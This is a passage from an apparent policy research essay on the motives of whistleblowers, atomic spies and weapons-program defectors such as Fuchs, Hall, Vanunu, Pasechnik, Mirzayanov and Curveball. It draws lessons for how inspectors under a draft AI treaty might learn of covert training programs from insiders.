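Character explains only part of why some insiders report wrongdoing and others don't. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartuli and others in which more altruistic employees were more likely to report a manager. But some of the drug company whistleblowers did not claim unusual virtue. One told Kesselheim and colleagues that they might not have been so brave over a diaper rash cream, and that they had acted because they feared the drug would kill someone. The same person might have kept quiet about a milder fraud.

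The route a person takes also affects which motives researchers find. The figure for money is low among the 30 well-known whistleblowers partly because few of them had any reward on offer. A foreign intelligence service can pay for secrets, but a newspaper normally does not. The figure for moral motives is high partly because whistleblowers, by definition, must have some wrongdoing to report, whereas a spy can sell any secret that has a buyer. Even someone who reports mainly out of resentment can usually cite a moral reason.

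Differences in coding probably widen the gap. Kesselheim and colleagues relied on what people said about themselves, which PERSEREC's coders treat with suspicion. Beri and Baker were more careful, and argue that self-presentation does not explain their result. But they ruled out money as a motive in 22 of their 30 cases and did not rule out a moral motive in any. It is much easier to establish that nobody offered a person money than that the person had no moral motive. Manning counts as morally motivated or unclear in Beri and Baker's dataset, but PERSEREC's coders have no such category and had to record her under another.

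Self-presentation cannot explain all the evidence. Fiorin found that unpaid staff were more than twice as likely to report an absent colleague when the report might have consequences, which suggests that some wanted to stop the absences. Even so, about 85 percent reported nobody.

The route insiders took and the way researchers coded their cases probably explain much of the gap, although measuring how much each contributes would require applying one codebook to both groups. If so, potential spies and potential whistleblowers overlap. An engineer who is both resentful and alarmed might go to an inspectorate or to a foreign intelligence service, depending on which she could reach and which she trusted.

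### Secret programs in harsher states

About 73 percent of the well-known cases took place in the United States. Many of these whistleblowers could turn to reporters, courts or regulators that their employer did not control. An engineer in an authoritarian state may have no one independent to turn to except foreigners. Telling them would resemble espionage or defection more than whistleblowing, so the motives of American whistleblowers may be a poor guide to hers.

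The wrongdoing would also differ from the most common types among the 30 cases, fraud and safety violations, which the whistleblower's own society generally condemns. A government might order a covert AI program and present it as national defence. Butler and colleagues suggest that the public admires whistleblowers more readily when it can see the harm. They contrast Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, with the more divisive Snowden. In a 2017 version of their paper, the prospect of public judgment encouraged reporting in some conditions and discouraged it in others. An engineer could expect her neighbours to call her a traitor if they see the program as protection.

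Both samples also include only people who succeeded. The drug company cases all ended in settlements, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only reports that worked. An employee whom the security services arrested before she could tell anyone would not appear in either sample. Selecting well-known cases adds another bias, since only four of the 30 sought anonymity. In a state that imprisons informants, nearly everyone who reported would want it, so the lists are least informative about the people an inspectorate would most need to reach.

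The Afghan experiment gives some idea of how fear affects reporting outside rich democracies. Although Fiorin's callers promised confidentiality, 75 percent of participants thought they might face problems for reporting a teacher's absence. These participants were about 8 percentage points less likely to report than the others, a large difference given that at most 15 percent of any group reported. An engineer who risked a long prison sentence, or harm to her family, would have much more reason to stay silent than someone reporting an absent teacher.

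At least two-thirds of the well-known whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but it often continued for years. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was three years. By comparison, 1,000 chips could break the draft treaty's training limit in about twelve days.

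## Scientists who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union

The whistleblower studies mostly concern fraud and safety violations, not secret work on a new weapon. A covert AI program would more closely resemble the Manhattan Project, the wartime American, British and Canadian effort to make the first atomic bombs. About 200,000 people worked on it, many without knowing what it was for, and several of those who did know told the Soviet Union about it.

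Two records describe these scientists, one from the American side and one from the Soviet side. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, draws on confessions, court testimony and letters from scientists. Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook No.1* contains passages that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer turned journalist, copied from KGB files in the 1990s. KGB officers wrote most of these passages before any arrest, so those passages don't contain excuses made by prisoners, but the officers had reason to impress Moscow with their agents. The KGB limited what Vassiliev could see, according to the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online*, and its archive remains closed, so nobody can check what he left out.

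### Three spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the Communist Party as a student because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to resist Hitler. He fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. When he learned that his wartime research in Birmingham was for an atomic bomb, he approached Soviet intelligence through another Communist. From December 1943 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the uranium that a bomb needs. At one meeting there he handed over 50 pages. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. After the war he headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and kept spying until early 1949.

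Fuchs confessed in January 1950 to an officer of MI5, the British security service. He said he had trusted Soviet policy completely and had believed the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death. He had kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, which he called "controlled schizophrenia". He said he later came to disapprove of many Soviet actions and stopped spying. This may be true, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021), a study first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that he had somehow discovered the investigation. He also still hoped to keep his job at Harwell when he confessed. After nine years in prison he moved to East Germany, where he gave KGB officers an account that suited them, as his earlier one had suited MI5, saying that bourgeois ideology had misled him for a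 time.

Theodore Hall was 19 and working at Los Alamos when he came to New York on leave in October 1944. He wanted to speak to a Soviet official but did not know any, so he walked into the office of a company that distributed Soviet films and told its director that he had an important military matter to discuss. The director refused to hear it and suggested a war correspondent, Sergei Kurnakov, who also worked for Soviet intelligence. According to Kurnakov's report, the two talked for almost an hour about politics and education while Hall grew more nervous and started biting his nails. Then Hall explained the atomic bomb and handed over a neatly written summary, without asking for money.

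Saville Sax, Hall's former Harvard roommate, took a copy to the Soviet consulate and became his courier. In the spring of 1945 Sax travelled to New Mexico by bus. When an official questioned him, he said he wanted to see the university, and he attended several lectures there. He copied Hall's notes in milk onto a newspaper and burned the originals. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, believe Hall was the first to tell Moscow about implosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. American codebreakers later identified Hall from Soviet cables, but the government would not reveal its evidence in court. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he remained free and made a career in biology at Cambridge.

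David Greenglass was an Army machinist who made moulds for the explosive charges. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16. He learned what the laboratory was building from his wife, Ruth, who had heard it from the people who wanted to recruit him, including his sister Ethel and her husband, Julius Rosenberg. According to a KGB cable of December 1944, Greenglass agreed after thinking it over and reported that some colleagues thought the Soviet Union, as the main ally, ought to know about the work. This account reached Moscow through his wife and Rosenberg, who both wanted him to look willing.

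A Soviet official who met Greenglass in New York asked him for a formula for the explosive charges, but Greenglass could not supply it. Greenglass gave a courier sketches, written descriptions and a list of people who might also help. The courier later offered to visit him again, but the courier's superior thought it was not worth the trouble. Greenglass took $850 for his information and, shortly before his arrest in 1950, another $5,000 to flee the country. He pleaded guilty and testified against the Rosenbergs, whom the United States executed.

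### Communism, family and fear of a monopoly

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy attributed all the betrayals it knew of, which did not include Hall's, to Communism. It adopted a Canadian royal commission's view that Communist membership or sympathy was the main reason for the spying, and also speculated about scientists' arrogance and neglect of the liberal arts. Communism explains Fuchs's case well, because he volunteered and, in February 1945, turned down $1,000, saying the Soviet Union needed the money more.

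But communist belief did not always lead to spying, even among people with access to secrets. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the bomb project, had joined the Communist Party around 1936, according to a friend's report in the KGB file. In March 1942 he told this friend about the bomb, apparently because the friend had scoffed at the idea that one weapon could destroy a city. He regretted it at once and swore the friend to silence, though he said he hoped the Soviets knew about the bomb. The friend was a KGB courier and reported everything. Three years later, KGB officers in New York were still complaining that they had made no progress with Hiskey.

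Family ties mattered most for Greenglass, whose wife, sister and brother-in-law together drew him into spying. Fuchs's sister only helped him continue, by letting him meet his courier at her home. Both men's families also played a part in ending the spying. Fuchs told the authorities at Harwell that his father was moving to the Soviet zone of Germany, and later said he had told them because he lacked the courage to resolve his doubts alone. Greenglass gave the evidence against his sister.

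Hall's reasons are harder to classify. He had lost much of his enthusiasm for the Young Communist League because he found its leaders narrow-minded, and he told Kurnakov he worried that people would stagnate once Communism had solved their problems. Asked why he would reveal American secrets, he called the Soviet Union "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". He also argued that since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, the Soviet Union had to keep up with the work or face blackmail at the peace conference.

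The first reason depends on faith in the Soviet Union, but someone could hold the second, a belief about power, without liking the Soviet Union. Hall kept only the second in his later statements. He wrote in 1997 that he had feared the consequences of an American atomic monopoly if a depression followed the war. Elsewhere he suggested that the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s if the Soviet Union had not had one. He may have left out his trust in Stalin's government because it had become embarrassing.

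The Nation names Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat as other project scientists who shared the worry, and reports that Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share information. So fear of a monopoly alone did not lead scientists to give secrets to the Soviets. Bohr was famous enough to reach the president, whereas Hall was an unknown teenager with a Communist friend. The New York officers thought handing over the report had been Sax's idea.

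An AI researcher could make Hall's second argument today. If her government were secretly training a forbidden model, she might fear that one state would soon be able to dictate to all the others. She could give the methods to a rival, as Hall did, or tell inspectors so that they could stop the program under the agreement. The same reasoning could keep her quiet. If she believed that the rival was cheating too, she would think that her own program preserved the balance and that exposing it alone would create the monopoly she feared. An inspectorate could weaken her belief that the rival was cheating by showing staff on each side good evidence that the other was complying.

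Money was a minor motive, and the KGB distrusted people who wanted it. When one scientist offered his findings, Moscow judged him unreliable because only money motivated him. A source in Cambridge, whom the KGB called Eric, was offended when his contact paid him more than his expenses. Fuchs later accepted payments, but he told his courier that he did so to prove his loyalty, having heard that the KGB used money to make its agents feel morally bound to it.

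Comfort could also prevent spying. In February 1945, an engineer code-named Persian, who was already a source, refused a job at one of the project's secret sites. The job paid $5 a week more, but the site had no family housing, and he would have had to leave his New York apartment and a hotel in which he had invested $20,000. Moscow told its officers to appeal to his sense of duty and offer to compensate him.

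### Why security did not stop them

The Americans did not vet Fuchs. The British government had Gestapo reports that named him as a Communist, but it could not verify them, and it assured the Americans in writing that he was trustworthy. The Army officers who ran the project accepted this assurance because Britain was a sovereign ally. They would have had trouble investigating him anyway, since he had spent most of his life in an enemy country.

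The project also had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly, and almost all the American scientists agreed that they could not have finished the bomb on schedule without their British and Canadian colleagues. Many of the world's best physicists sympathised with the Soviet Union, so strict political vetting would have deprived the project of talent. Hall passed his security check even though his sympathies were obvious, according to the Kirkus review of Albright and Kunstel's *Bombshell*.

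Army intelligence and the FBI, which were hostile to each other, divided the work of catching spies, and the FBI had no responsibility for investigating project staff until 1947. Security officers tried to keep Soviet agents out, but they also spent much of their effort on German, Italian and Japanese ones. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites, adds that General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, was anxious to hide its enormous budget from Congress, and that this may have drawn effort away from finding Soviet spies.

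Compartmentation kept the secret from most employees but not from theorists. Karl Cohen, who directed theoretical work on gaseous diffusion in New York, told the congressional committee that Britain's theorists worked on every part of the project. Fuchs understood the process so well that he could have reconstructed the whole American program from scattered pieces of information. In December 1943 he attended a meeting, chaired by Groves, that went through the planned plant almost component by component. A covert AI program would have the same problem with its best researchers, because someone who decides how to train a model has to know how the parts fit together.

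Klaus Fuchs's colleagues noticed nothing wrong. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, called him one of the most valuable men in the division, and he had a reputation for following security rules scrupulously. In Shaw and Sellers's critical path model, his Communist past would count as a predisposition, but he did not show the visible bad behaviour that should follow.

### How much time the spying saved

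The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. It was a copy of the American plutonium design, which spies had supplied twice. The design was especially useful because the Western allies had bought most of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviets could make plutonium from the ore left to them, but separating enough uranium for the simpler type of bomb would have taken longer.

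Early estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet program varied widely. Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, thought Fuchs alone might have advanced it by up to a year. The congressional committee put the combined effect of four suspected or proven spies at 18 months or more. William Laurence, a *New York Times* science writer, thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least three years and perhaps ten, but gave no calculation.

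Historians with access to Soviet sources still disagree about how much time the spying saved. David Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years. Michael Gordin doubts that the spying necessarily saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything they received, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cautiously sides with Holloway because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, though it treats his figure as an informed guess. Soviet engineers also learned which problems they had to solve from the Smyth Report, the US government's own account of the project, published in August 1945.

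Gordin's point about uncertainty matters for inspectors. The leaders of the Soviet project had reason to expect execution if the first test failed, and a single spy's drawings might have been an FBI trick. A second source who did not know about the first made the design credible. Inspectors trying to persuade several governments that a covert AI program exists would likewise gain more from a second, independent insider than from more detail from the first.

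The end of the monopoly may not have had the effect Hall wanted. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention, but he agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter the Americans. If the spying helped him get the bomb sooner, it may have made the Korean War more likely, even if it also restrained the United States elsewhere.

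### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like the Manhattan Project, AI development relies on scarce talent from many countries and has staff who believe the whole world has a stake in the result. Vetting by nationality would therefore shut out people who are hard to replace. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer whom the United States deported on unproven suspicion of spying. He went on to build missiles for China. Strict background checks could also put a conscientious AI project at a disadvantage against rivals who hire anyone.

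Educated people in many countries admired the Soviet Union's ideology, an advantage no government has now. It was also an ally during the war, which made betrayal easier to excuse. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests nationalism and the open-source ideal, the belief that software should be free for anyone to inspect and use, as motives for future AI spies. Similarly, the congressional committee thought that Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied in Canada, had partly justified himself by the tradition of free exchange among scientists. But May was also a committed Communist who reported to a Soviet officer, whereas belief in open science has no state or recruiting officers behind it.

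The study also predicts that money will matter more in AI than it did at Los Alamos, because private firms do most of the research and the penalties for stealing their secrets are lighter. This prediction fits theft from an ordinary company better than theft from a covert state program, which could threaten its staff with penalties like those the atomic spies faced.

The value of stolen AI secrets depends on what a rival lacks. If progress comes mainly from larger training runs, a stolen algorithm helps little without the chips to use it. If it comes from a few ideas, one researcher could carry away something as useful as the implosion design was to the Soviet Union. Scher describes small experiments that led to about half of the innovations in two leading models, which suggests that ideas would be worth stealing even though chips matter too.

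Exposing a breach requires far less information than helping a rival build the technology. Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. The congressional committee thought that such espionage needed a trained specialist who had access to critical information and was willing to sacrifice his country, and that only a few hundred people had the necessary knowledge and position. An inspectorate would mainly need to learn that a program exists and where it is. Greenglass disappointed the Soviets because he could not explain the physics, but he could have told inspectors both of those things.

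Fuchs and Hall both later said they had meant to reveal only that work on the bomb was going on. In an extract from his confession, the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs says that the Russians then asked for details and he agreed. Hall said that he had planned only one brief meeting. His claim is doubtful, because Kurnakov recorded him offering further meetings to report on experiments. Fuchs's version is more believable, since a spy service has good reason to ask for more. Burkett's principle of commitment would explain why Fuchs found it hard to refuse once he had started. An inspectorate could ask for less, promise staff that it would never ask how the model works, and keep that promise.

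## Insiders who exposed secret weapons programs

Fuchs and Hall helped a rival copy a weapon that the United States itself revealed in August 1945. A few later insiders came closer to what treaty drafters hope for by telling outsiders that a weapons program existed, or how far it had got, while their own government was hiding it. The best known are a technician in Israel, an engineer in Taiwan, three Soviet scientists and an Iraqi general. A seventh man, whom intelligence officers called Curveball, described Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

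At least three of these governments had broken a promise. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, Taiwan had said in 1976 that it would not extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and Iraq had to give up its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret its technician exposed was not a breach of that treaty.

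### A technician with a camera

Mordechai Vanunu worked at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert, from November 1976 to October 1985, according to the indictment summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction*. He spent most of those years in Machon 2, which looked like a small office building with a canteen. Staff extracted plutonium and shaped it into bomb parts on six levels beneath the building. Seymour Hersh reports in *The Samson Option* that only 150 of Dimona's 2,700 employees worked there, and that staff bricked over the lifts before foreign visits. American inspectors in the 1960s noticed fresh plaster and paint but never found the underground plant.

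Foot's *'No view on it'* dates the start of Vanunu's disillusionment to Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Vanunu, whose family had moved from Morocco, began to question how Israel treated Palestinians and its own poor. He joined protests, and the Shin Bet, the internal security service, began questioning him. In 1985 he was listed for redundancy. He carried a camera into the plant in the backpack he used as a part-time student, and photographed the equipment on night shifts, when few people were around. He left Israel in January 1986, and the Sunday Times published his story that October.

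Vanunu has always described his motive as a duty to inform the public. After his release from prison he told the BBC that he had wanted to save Israel from "a new Holocaust", The Independent reported. Peter Hounam, the reporter who first interviewed him at length, mostly agrees. In Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* he writes that Vanunu became alarmed when the plant began making tritium and lithium 6, which meant that Israel was working on hydrogen and neutron bombs. Hounam doubts that Vanunu would have spoken out if Israel had made only a few bombs to deter an attack. Engineers in a covert AI program might likewise accept a small project but object once it grew.

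His acting editor, Fallon, thought Vanunu was less sure of himself. *The Vanunu I knew was naive, confused, an easy target* describes a frightened man with "only a half-formed idea" of what he was doing, who had coveted a scientist's job but was not clever enough to get it. Kirkus Reviews' *Triple Cross*, a review of a book about the case, mentions a tormenting sense of wasted potential, which resembles the private failure that Charney found in convicted spies. In an interview that Nuclear Resister's *Nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu gives 1st interview to Hebrew-language Israeli press* reproduces, Vanunu denied that he wanted revenge for losing his job or that he received $75,000, as had been claimed. The accounts disagree about whether Dimona dismissed him to save money or because of his politics, but in all of them he took the photographs after he knew that his job was at risk. He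 therefore had both a moral objection and a grievance when he acted, and nobody can now tell how much each one moved him.

Vanunu might not have gone public without a chance meeting. He carried two undeveloped rolls of film across Asia with no plan for them and reached Sydney, where he converted to Christianity. While painting his church, he met Oscar Guerrero, a Colombian freelance journalist who was short of money. Guerrero persuaded him that he owed the story to the world. The Australian press and Time magazine's local correspondent turned it down before the Sunday Times took an interest.

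The Sunday Times had recently embarrassed itself by publishing forged Hitler diaries, so it checked Vanunu thoroughly, and its reporters questioned him for about a month in Sydney and London. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, found that the flow rates Vanunu quoted for the plant matched the quantities of plutonium he described, as the newspaper's *Revealed* (1986) reported. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs, examined the photographs and a transcript. American analysts also accepted most of the account, but they doubted Vanunu's figure of more than 200 warheads because the photographs showed no sign of the extra cooling the reactor would have needed to produce that much plutonium. Vanunu had described a new cooling unit to Barnaby, but according to Hersh the analysts did not receive that part of the interview.

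The checking gave Israel time to find him. The newspaper asked the Israeli embassy for comment, and Hounam has since learned that Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, was already following them. A Mossad agent who called herself Cindy began a romance with Vanunu in London and took him to Rome on 30 September 1986. Other agents drugged him there and shipped him to Israel. With their only witness gone, the editors argued over whether he was a fraud. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam recalls resisting demands to kill the story. The newspaper published it on 5 October. An Israeli court sentenced Vanunu to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than eleven of them in solitary confinement. After his release, the authorities barred him from leaving the country or talking to foreigners. Hounam wrote in 2004 that the plutonium plant was still running.

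### The CIA's man in Taiwan

Chang Hsien-yi was a colonel and deputy director of the institute responsible for Taiwan's nuclear weapons project, and he was well paid, according to the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*. The CIA recruited him in the early 1980s, and he informed for several years before he left Taiwan.

At his 2017 book launch, he said he had feared that "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons", the Taipei Times (2017) reported. Eric Cheung of CNN found that he still thought he had made the right decision. These accounts don't show whether his fear came before the CIA approached him or grew afterwards, and a former agent has good reason to prefer the first version. The Taipei Times also reported that Chang Jung-feng, who advised a former president on national security, called him a traitor who had deprived Taiwan of a deterrent.

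The CIA had already concluded in 1974 that Taiwan ran its nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind", the Taipei Times (1999) reports. Chang added details that American officials could use to press Taiwan. By January 1988 his information was so specific that they expected Taiwanese intelligence to identify him, according to a text from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. American officials therefore got him out of Taiwan. The Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* reports that a company registered in the United States provided a work visa as cover. Chang flew to Seattle through Hong Kong with a new passport, and his wife travelled separately through Japan.

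The United States could check Chang's story by demanding access, and Taiwan depended on American support. Within about two months, Taiwan stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). It also shut down its research reactor. Taiwan issued a warrant for Chang's arrest, and he went into exile.

Ta-you Wu, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek, stopped an earlier plan without telling any foreigner. He persuaded Chiang to reject the Defence Ministry's 1967 proposal for producing plutonium. Some officers later called him a traitor anyway, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Like Niels Bohr, Wu could speak to a president. The wider project still continued for another twenty years.

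### Biopreparat, the largest secret

The Soviet biological weapons program is the main case because it was so big and lasted so long. In 1973, a year after the convention that banned such weapons, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as civilian. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) list five main Biopreparat centres and 40 additional facilities. Their staff worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Ebola and Marburg viruses. An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

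Vladimir Pasechnik, a physicist by training, was in his late thirties when he got the chance to run his own institute in Leningrad, doing what he understood to be civilian work. The Spectator (1993), drawing on his own account, reports that nobody told him directly why the institute existed and that its work began in earnest only in 1980. He then realized he was helping to develop weapons. The Irish Times article *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that in 1985, after another Biopreparat laboratory had developed a deadlier strain of plague, officials asked his institute to refine the process. He defected to Britain in October 1989, four to nine years after he must have begun to doubt the official story.

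Pasechnik claimed that he learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty. The claim served his interests, and he had directed an institute for years, so there is reason to doubt it. It is still somewhat believable, because the officials who divided up the secret had no reason to tell their scientists that the work was illegal. His reasons for defecting are poorly documented and mostly have to be inferred. He had wanted a centre for basic research and got a branch of the weapons industry, so both conscience and disappointment at being deceived may have moved him.

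Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, was first deputy director of Biopreparat and knew that it developed biological weapons. He told the US Congress that he had worked on them for nearly twenty years (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). He defected to the United States in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. By his own later account, a tour of American laboratories in December 1991 convinced him that the United States had no such program, although his superiors had always insisted that it did. If that is right, he left within about a year of his first serious doubts, after working contentedly on the weapons for most of his career.

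Hall's argument about balance would have given Alibek a reason to stay for as long as he thought the Americans were cheating too. He lost that reason when he saw their laboratories. His case supports showing AI staff on each side that the other is complying. But it rests on one man's explanation, and Alibek also had personal reasons to leave in 1992, when the Soviet state had just collapsed and an expert on its secrets could expect a welcome abroad.

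The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the defector Ken Alibek's alarming statements made him a familiar figure on Capitol Hill. He said that Russian specialists had gone to Iraq and North Korea, and in 1998 he told RFE/RL (1998) that Russia was still developing biological weapons, which Russian officials denied. A defector whose standing depends on his warnings has a reason to keep making them, so Alibek's later claims deserve more caution than his accounts of what he knew firsthand.

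Pasechnik provided the first glimpse of Biopreparat, and Alibek confirmed it after arriving in a different country more than two years later, according to the obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*. Another obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, reports Alibek as saying that Pasechnik's disclosures led Mikhail Gorbachev to end the program. But the Soviet government did not admit that the program had existed, and Boris Yeltsin was the first to acknowledge it officially. The Spectator printed Pasechnik's account in January 1993, more than three years after he defected. The public learned of the largest known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention much later than the governments that had the evidence.

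### A chemist in Moscow

Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked for almost three decades at the Moscow institute that developed the nerve agents now called Novichok, revealed his secret to newspapers in his own country. Staff called such places a "yashik", or box. They had good pay and extra privileges and felt they were working for a good cause, according to Baltimore Sun reports that Lowry (2018) reprints.

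Outskirts Press' *Biography of Dr. Vil Mirzayanov* says Mirzayanov objected because chemical weapons work went ahead at full speed in the Gorbachev years while Soviet leaders denied it. He raised the matter inside his institute without success. In 1991 he published a short article hinting at the program. Few people noticed it apart from his employer and the KGB, and he lost his job. In autumn 1992 he gave the Baltimore Sun an interview and, with another scientist, wrote a fuller article for Moscow News. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so at most six years passed between Mirzayanov's first objections and his first article.

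This version comes from the publisher of his memoir and probably reflects his own telling. An AFP report carried by Arab News dates the dismissal to 1992. He had already written the first article by either date, so losing his job cannot explain why he started, though it may explain why he went further. In a 2018 article on NDTV, Will Englund, the reporter who interviewed him in 1992, credits the disclosure to "the scruples of a brave scientist". Englund had reason to protect a good source, but he also had several chances to notice a grudge.

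Security police raided the homes of three scientists on 22 October 1992 and held Mirzayanov in Lefortovo prison for 11 days, followed by house arrest. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016), an article on Russian scientists whom the state prosecuted, describes how the government retroactively applied a secret decree to make his revelations a crime. Two other men got into trouble for talking about chemical weapons. They were a scientist named Uglev, who had also revealed current work, and Vladimir Petrenko, a former army lieutenant. Petrenko had volunteered in 1982 to test a protective suit, and then developed breathing and liver disorders. He had a plain personal grievance and spoke about old research, while Mirzayanov spoke about weapons that his institute had only recently developed.

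Readers in 1992 could not test Mirzayanov's claims because he withheld the formulas. The Los Angeles Times (1992) could only repeat the Moscow News account of an agent "significantly" more effective than VX, the deadliest known nerve agent. But the Russian government charged him with revealing state secrets, which suggested that his claims were true, since governments do not usually bring that charge over invented information. Foreigners got firmer proof in 2018, when British investigators identified Novichok as the poison used on a former Russian spy in Salisbury.

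### A general who fled and a refugee who lied

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's cousin and son-in-law, had overseen both the building and the hiding of Iraq's banned weapons. On the night of 7 August 1995 he drove to Jordan with his brother and their wives, who were Saddam's daughters. Kamel told Fischer, in *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, that he had acted in his country's interests, but no account suggests that the weapons troubled him, and the same interview describes him as a true hard-liner responsible for brutal repression. Middle East Quarterly more convincingly attributes his defection to a quarrel with Saddam's son Uday over money and prestige. Uday was also taking over weapons production, which Kamel regarded as his own. The quarrel had become bitter in 1994, about a year before Kamel fled.

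On 22 August Kamel talked to UN weapons inspectors in Amman for about three hours, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). Rolf Ekeus, who led the inspectors, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that after Kamel fled, an "almost hysterical" Iraqi official had begged him to visit Baghdad before Amman. Iraq then released large quantities of documents about its past weapons programs, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament recorded in Hansard (1995). The Iraqi government could not know what Kamel would say, so it had reason to confess first. The sudden loss of a senior manager could also push the host of a covert AI program to confess, even if the manager told inspectors little.

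Kamel went back to Iraq in February 1996, and his relatives killed him soon afterwards. Woods, Palkki and Stout quote one of them boasting of cutting off a "treacherous branch" of the family. A cousin who had defected with the brothers stayed abroad and was living in Europe in 2003, according to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003).

Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, and that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and missiles. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* notes that Newsweek reported this only years later, in early 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Until then he was best known for exposing how far Iraq had deceived the inspectors.

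By then American officials preferred a different witness. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer from Baghdad, flew to Munich on a tourist visa in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making germ weapons in trucks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, CIA officials later concluded that he had combined facts, internet research and office gossip, and that he simply wanted a German visa. Because he had no secret to disclose, his case can't show when an insider's doubts begin.

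In 2011 the Iraqi defector known as Curveball admitted to the Guardian that he had invented his story about Iraq's secret biological weapons program, and said he had done it to topple Saddam (interview reprinted by Common Dreams, 2011). DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report* reports that he denied lying to win asylum, pointing out that Germany had granted it on 13 March 2000. That date does not rule out asylum as a motive, because the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had been questioning him since December 1999. The BND also rewarded him with a salary and housing, and in 2005 it threatened to withdraw both if he spoke to the Los Angeles Times, which gave him a reason not to correct his story.

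Curveball's lie succeeded because nobody who relied on it had tested it. American analysts received his reports secondhand from the Germans. A US presidential commission, whose findings 911plus reproduces, criticised American defence intelligence for not even trying to validate them. Some CIA officers had doubts, and one warned the agency's director, George Tenet, late on the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell was due to address the UN Security Council in February 2003. The officer said Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and that he was exhausted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Powell's claim about Iraqi biological weapons relied mainly on Curveball, and the invasion of Iraq followed within weeks.

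Kamel acted from wounded pride and mostly told the truth, whereas Curveball claimed a noble aim and lied. An insider's motive is therefore a poor guide to whether inspectors should believe him. They would learn more by asking for evidence that a specialist could test, such as the photographs and numbers Vanunu brought. The draft AI treaty's promise of asylum to whistleblowers would attract some people like Curveball. Inspectors could visit a data center that such a person named, but if they found nothing, they would still have to decide whether he had lied or the owner had moved the chips.

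### Does conscience act alone?

The table codes each man's motives. "Yes" means his own words and other people's accounts, or his conduct, support the motive. "Claimed" means the motive rests mainly on his own word. "Alleged" means others assert it but he denies it. Some judgments are close, and another coder would change a few.

| Insider | Moral objection | Fear of the weapon | Grievance | Power struggle | Asylum | Payment |
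|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanunu | Yes | Yes | Alleged | No sign | No sign | Alleged |
| Chang | Unclear | Claimed | No sign | No sign | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pasechnik | Probable | Unclear | Unclear | No sign | Unclear | No sign |
| Alibek | Claimed | Unclear | Unclear | No sign | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mirzayanov | Yes | Unclear | No sign before he spoke | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Kamel | Claimed | No sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign |
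| Curveball | Claimed | No sign | Claimed, against the regime | No sign | Alleged | Alleged |

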